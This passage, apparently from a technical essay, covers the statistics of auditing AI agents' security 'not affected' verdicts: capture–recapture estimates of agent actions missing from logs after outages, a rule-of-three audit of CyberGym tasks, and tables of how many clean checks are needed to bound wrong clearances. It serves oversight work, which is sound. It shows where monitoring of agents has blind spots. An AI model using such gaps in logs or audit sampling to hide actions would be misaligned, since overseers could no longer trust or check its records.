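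Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much a shared cause of missing records can distort an estimate. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly shutting down software that delivered two of the logs, then estimated how many actions were missing from every log. When the estimate also used a record of the system's final state, its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs; another 23 runs failed integrity checks. When the estimate used only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in ten runs. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so their overlap was a poor guide to what both had missed, yet the intervals were narrow enough to look trustworthy.

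### Audits of AI verdicts

No published study appears to have used any of these four methods on AI agents' not-affected claims. The closest is an audit in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026). CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that require agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ding and Wu had a language model check, in two separate rounds, whether each task's description, patch and program versions all concerned the same flaw. For 1,134 of the tasks, neither round found an inconsistency.

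Reviewers then examined a random 40 of those 1,134 tasks without seeing the model's verdicts and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 7.5% of the negative verdicts, or about 85 tasks, could still be wrong. Ding and Wu point out that this limit doesn't account for mistakes by the reviewers. It also excludes the 107 tasks on which the model's two rounds disagreed, which experts had settled separately.

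That is a careful use of the rule, and it shows how little 40 checks can establish. The verdicts also concerned the consistency of documents and code, not whether an attacker could exploit a product.

Sampling has exposed many misses elsewhere. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by the language model Qwen, including records the model had not flagged. The audit found 62 misses and eight false alarms. Checking only the flagged records would have revealed none of the misses.

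According to Theodoro, researchers have also used capture–recapture to estimate how complete language models' security audits were, and have applied it to models that look for labelling errors. In the labelling work, the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count. Both projects estimated how many findings were missing, not how many "not affected" verdicts were wrong.

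### From the average to a single claim

An audit applies only to the agent and the kind of cases that the analyst sampled. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require everyone to settle on the selection method before looking at the audit results. If a team finds mistakes in a sample, changes the agent's instructions to correct them and then rechecks the same sample, it can no longer use a clean result to put an upper limit on the error rate for other cases. The audit also doesn't carry over to a new model, because the 150 hours of checking covered the old model's verdicts. Even a clearance that the analyst confirmed can go out of date when the product's code changes.

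The upper limit on the error rate for the whole sample may also be far too low for part of it. If only 15 of 300 clean checks were of Java projects, the error rate for Java could still be as high as 18%.

The table shows how many cleared cases an analyst would need to check, without finding a mistake, to be 95% confident that 10,000 clearances contain no more than a given number of mistakes. It assumes that reviewers never err.

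| Wrong clearances the analyst wants to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 294 | 147 hours |
| 10 or more | 2,588 | 1,294 hours |
| Any at all | 9,500 | 4,750 hours |

The number of cases the analyst must recheck grows roughly in inverse proportion to the number of mistakes allowed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, in general, choosing the cases more cleverly can't avoid this. To be 95% sure that no clearance is wrong, the analyst would have to recheck 95% of them.

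After 294 clean checks, there could still be 99 wrong clearances among the 10,000, and they could all concern one product, like the many wrong verdicts on asciinema. A customer who runs that product learns almost nothing from the average error rate. Somebody has to examine the evidence for a particular clearance to find out whether it is right.
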